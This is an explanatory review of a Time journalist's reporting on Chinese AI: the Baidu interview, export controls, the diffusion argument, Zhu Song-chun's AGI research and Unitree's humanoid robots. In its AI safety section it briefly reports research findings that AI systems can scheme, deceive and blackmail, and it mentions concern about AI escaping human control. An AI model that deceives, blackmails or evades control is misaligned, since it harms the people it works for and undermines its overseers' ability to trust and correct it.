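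Campbell revealed his own doubts about American policy in some of his questions. He asked whether it was helpful for the United States to talk about AI "in terms of an arms race". Li replied that Americans treated AGI like the Manhattan Project, the wartime atomic bomb programme, whereas China wanted AI to make its factories cheaper and more efficient. Campbell then said that the American push for safeguards seemed to have disappeared, and asked, "Do you feel that's reckless?" He suggested that the United States might step back and introduce "some proper regulation", as China had.

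Li didn't go along with this leading question. He agreed that there should be guardrails, but thought regulators should stay half a step behind the technology, watching how it developed before writing the rules. He believed that regulators who moved first would slow innovation, and that they were unlikely to understand AI better than its developers. That position is also convenient for his company, which needs permission to put driverless taxis on the road.

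Asked about unemployment, Li said that Baidu had helped many Chinese cities set up data labelling centres, which employed thousands of people. Campbell had described the pay and working conditions in such jobs in his 2019 article on "AI farms", but the published interview has no follow-up question about either.

### Person of the Year

Campbell interviewed Li while working on Time's Person of the Year issue for 2025, which honoured "the Architects of AI". He is the first-named author of the main feature, published on 11 December (Campbell, Chow and Perrigo, 2025). The byline doesn't show who wrote which passages, but he probably wrote most of the section on China, because parts of it reappear, lightly reworded, in his January feature.

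The joint feature covers DeepSeek's effect on American policy in more detail than Campbell's solo articles do. Sriram Krishnan, an adviser to Donald Trump, briefed senior White House officials on the company in the new administration's first week. Krishnan already believed the United States should build AI as fast as possible and remove regulations that got in the way. Dean Ball, who helped write the administration's AI plan, called DeepSeek "a wake-up call that we needed".

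Campbell and colleagues also described the reasoning behind Trump's decision in December 2025 to loosen export controls. White House officials thought Chinese developers would remain dependent on American technology if they could buy Nvidia chips that were good but not the best. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, had said in July that the aim was to get them "addicted". His remark spurred China to ban Nvidia chips altogether. Trump responded by allowing the sale of more powerful ones, with the US government taking 25% of the proceeds. Some people feared the chips would help China catch up.

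### The argument that China may win

In the January feature, Campbell argued that China could win the AI contest without building the most powerful systems, through diffusion, the spread of a technology into everyday use across an economy. He wrote that "real-world adoption may determine the race for AI dominance", and compared this with how the United States overtook Britain and Germany after the last industrial revolution.

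He began with evidence of China's progress. Its core AI industry was worth an estimated $160 billion to $170 billion in 2025. The country had more than 5,300 AI companies and six times as many generative AI patents as the United States. These figures show a great deal of activity but are weak evidence of how good the technology is.

Campbell also based his argument on price. Yan Junjie runs MiniMax, one of six start-ups known as China's "AI Tigers", which tries to match OpenAI's services at about a tenth of the cost. Yan told Campbell that many people in South and South-East Asia would balk at paying $200 a month for the most expensive version of ChatGPT. American companies were also interested in cheap models. Campbell reported that the head of Airbnb had dropped ChatGPT for Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, because it was "fast and cheap".

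Campbell wrote that every Chinese city and region was offering incentives to AI start-ups. AgiBot, which makes humanoid robots, had free premises in Shanghai. A chip company that spent $1 million on research could deduct $1.2 million from its taxable income, and the government was considering raising the deduction to $2 million. Under its AI+ plan, Beijing wanted AI in 90% of the economy by 2030, a goal whose wording Campbell called grandiose.

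His main examples of diffusion were machines. The head of the carmaker XPeng, He Xiaopeng, unveiled a humanoid robot that moved so naturally that people accused him of hiding a person inside, so he cut open its leg on stage to prove them wrong. He also planned to sell a six-wheeled vehicle carrying a two-seat aircraft for about $280,000. Peng Zhihui, AgiBot's co-founder, told Campbell that Shanghai's factories and universities gave his company good suppliers and engineers. AgiBot shipped 1,000 robots in 2024 and aimed to ship 10,000 in 2026.

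Baidu's driverless taxis had completed more than 17 million rides, the most of any company in the world, and were giving about 250,000 a week, roughly as many as Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company. Each company had about 1,000 cars in its main city, but Waymo's provided around a quarter of the ride-hailing trips in San Francisco, and Baidu's only 1% of those in Wuhan. Campbell took Baidu's small share as a sign of how much room it had to grow. But it also means that driverless taxis had spread much further into everyday life in San Francisco than in Wuhan.

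He also thought China's rules gave it an advantage. In the United States, companies can generally do whatever the law does not forbid, while Chinese companies need rules that explicitly allow a new product. Campbell argued that the American approach led to lawsuits and bickering once AI reached the streets, and pointed out that Uber, Ford and General Motors had sold, abandoned or paused driverless car projects. Waymo's success under the same American rules weakens this argument.

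Campbell accepted that chips were China's main weakness. Huawei's Ascend 910C had about 76% of the processing power of Nvidia's H200 and could move data in and out of memory two-thirds as fast. Trump had agreed to let Chinese companies buy the H200, but Beijing was reportedly blocking imports, presumably to make companies buy Chinese chips. The dispute was still unresolved when Trump met Xi Jinping in May 2026. The American trade representative said the two sides had not discussed chip export controls, according to *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS.

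Of the people Campbell interviewed, Jeffrey Ding, whose book on technology and great powers is about diffusion, addressed the argument most directly. He told Campbell that doing well on tests was different from making businesses more productive, but he thought the United States was "very well positioned" for a "diffusion marathon". Campbell noted that the United States had until then been far better than China at spreading new technologies through its economy. He did not really explain why AI would be different, so the "may" in his headline is an important qualification.

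### Zhu Song-chun's search for AGI

Campbell gave a large part of the feature to Zhu Song-chun, who does want to build AGI. Zhu earned his doctorate at Harvard, ran an AI research centre at the University of California, Los Angeles, and received $30 million in American government grants. He moved to Beijing in 2020, partly because of a Trump administration programme that investigated Chinese-American academics for spying. In Beijing he leads BigAI, a state-sponsored institute with 300 researchers.

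Zhu thinks large language models, the type of AI behind ChatGPT, will never be truly intelligent, because they learn by copying patterns from many examples. He told Campbell that such a system "can only solve tasks on that data set". This is too strong, since language models regularly handle tasks that were not in their training data. Zhu's alternative is TongTong, a computer character with her own motives who lives in a virtual city. She is supposed to choose a chair for reasons such as comfort or being close to a friend.

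Campbell attributed to Zhu the claim that TongTong can reason as well as a six-year-old. But Campbell wrote in his own voice, without citing test results, that TongTong had already proved more intuitive than models trained on large amounts of data.

### Is it really AGI against diffusion?

Later work in 2026 partly supports the contrast between an American race to AGI and a Chinese focus on diffusion. In March, Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributed Chinese developers' different priorities to both government policy and constraints on the industry, much as Li had. Thompson (2026), in *How China Thinks About AI*, recalled that several experts had long insisted that China was not "AGI-pilled", or convinced of AGI's importance, so Campbell was repeating a common view. But Chinese companies were also trying to build the best models. In July, O'Brien (2026), in *Chinese AI model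 takes US tech industry by surprise*, reported that Kimi K3, from the Beijing start-up Moonshot, was catching up with the best American models and led one ranking for coding. Campbell himself had reported that Zhu was pursuing AGI with state money and that Liang had said he wanted to "get out in front of the technology".

The American half of the contrast is also too simple. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces how technology companies promoted the idea of a race with China and used it to argue against regulation. What politicians and executives say about a race is therefore a poor guide to what American companies do. Those companies were spreading AI very quickly. According to the Person of the Year feature, ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users by late 2025, and nearly half of small American businesses were using a chatbot. The two countries seem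 to differ in emphasis, with the United States stronger in chips and China in manufacturing, but both are trying to build better models and get people to use them.

### Humanoid robots

Campbell returned to AI in machines with *The Robots Cometh*, a cover story published online on 23 July 2026. He travelled to Hangzhou for the first international media interview with Wang Xingxing, the founder of the robot maker Unitree. Wang showed him the GD01, a nine-foot robot that carries a pilot in its chest and can knock down walls. The Hong Kong China News Agency reported that it was the first Time cover to feature a Chinese entrepreneur since Li's eight years earlier.

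Unitree shipped more than 5,500 humanoid robots in 2025, more than any other company. Campbell quoted a Morgan Stanley forecast of up to 13 million humanoids in use worldwide by 2035 and a billion by 2050. Chinese companies had about 85% of the humanoid market in 2025, according to a Barclays report cited by Fortune (2026), but the whole market was only a little over 13,000 robots. MERICS, a German research institute that studies China, found that Chinese factories had installed more industrial robots in five years than all other countries combined. Most were fixed machines built for a single purpose, and humanoids were a tiny part of production. China's lead in industrial robots supports Campbell's argument about diffusion better than the humanoids he wrote about do.

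Wang told Campbell that humanoids were two to ten years from a "ChatGPT moment", when a robot could carry out 80% of spoken requests in a mostly unfamiliar place. Fortune (2026) noted in August that he had been more optimistic in 2025, when he expected the breakthrough within five years. Investors were less cautious, and Unitree's shares rose 460% on their first day of trading in Shanghai that week.

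### AI safety

Campbell has written little about AI safety. The January feature covers Chinese surveillance and military uses of AI, but not the possibility that people could lose control of advanced systems, even though Zhu was trying to build one. When Campbell called DeepSeek's claims "hotly contested", he linked to a Time article about a safety warning in the company's work, but only to question the number of chips.

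In the Person of the Year feature, Campbell and his colleagues wrote that researchers had found AI systems capable of scheming, deception and blackmail, and that AI might eventually outcompete humans. They interviewed the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT. His parents are suing OpenAI. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, told Time that nobody yet knew enough to measure the risk from advanced AI, but that he considered it significant. Because the article has three bylines, it is impossible to tell how much of this was Campbell's work.

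He states his own view most clearly in the Unitree story. He wrote that "while an LLM can suggest harm, a robot can enact it", and warned that criminals could hack a humanoid in someone's home or in a nursery. He also worried that robots would put people out of work and concentrate wealth in fewer hands. Wang answered that change would come gradually and that if people disliked robots in one kind of work, they could move them to another. That at least partly addresses the worry about jobs, but not the one about hacking.

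Other journalists and researchers have paid more attention to what China and the United States might do about the dangers of AI. In September 2026 Time published *How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous*, an opinion piece in which Gewirtz and Sheehan (2026) argued that neither country was ready to slow down but they still had plenty to discuss. The same month, the Otago Daily Times ran *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, which covered a question Campbell had not asked Li in the published interview.
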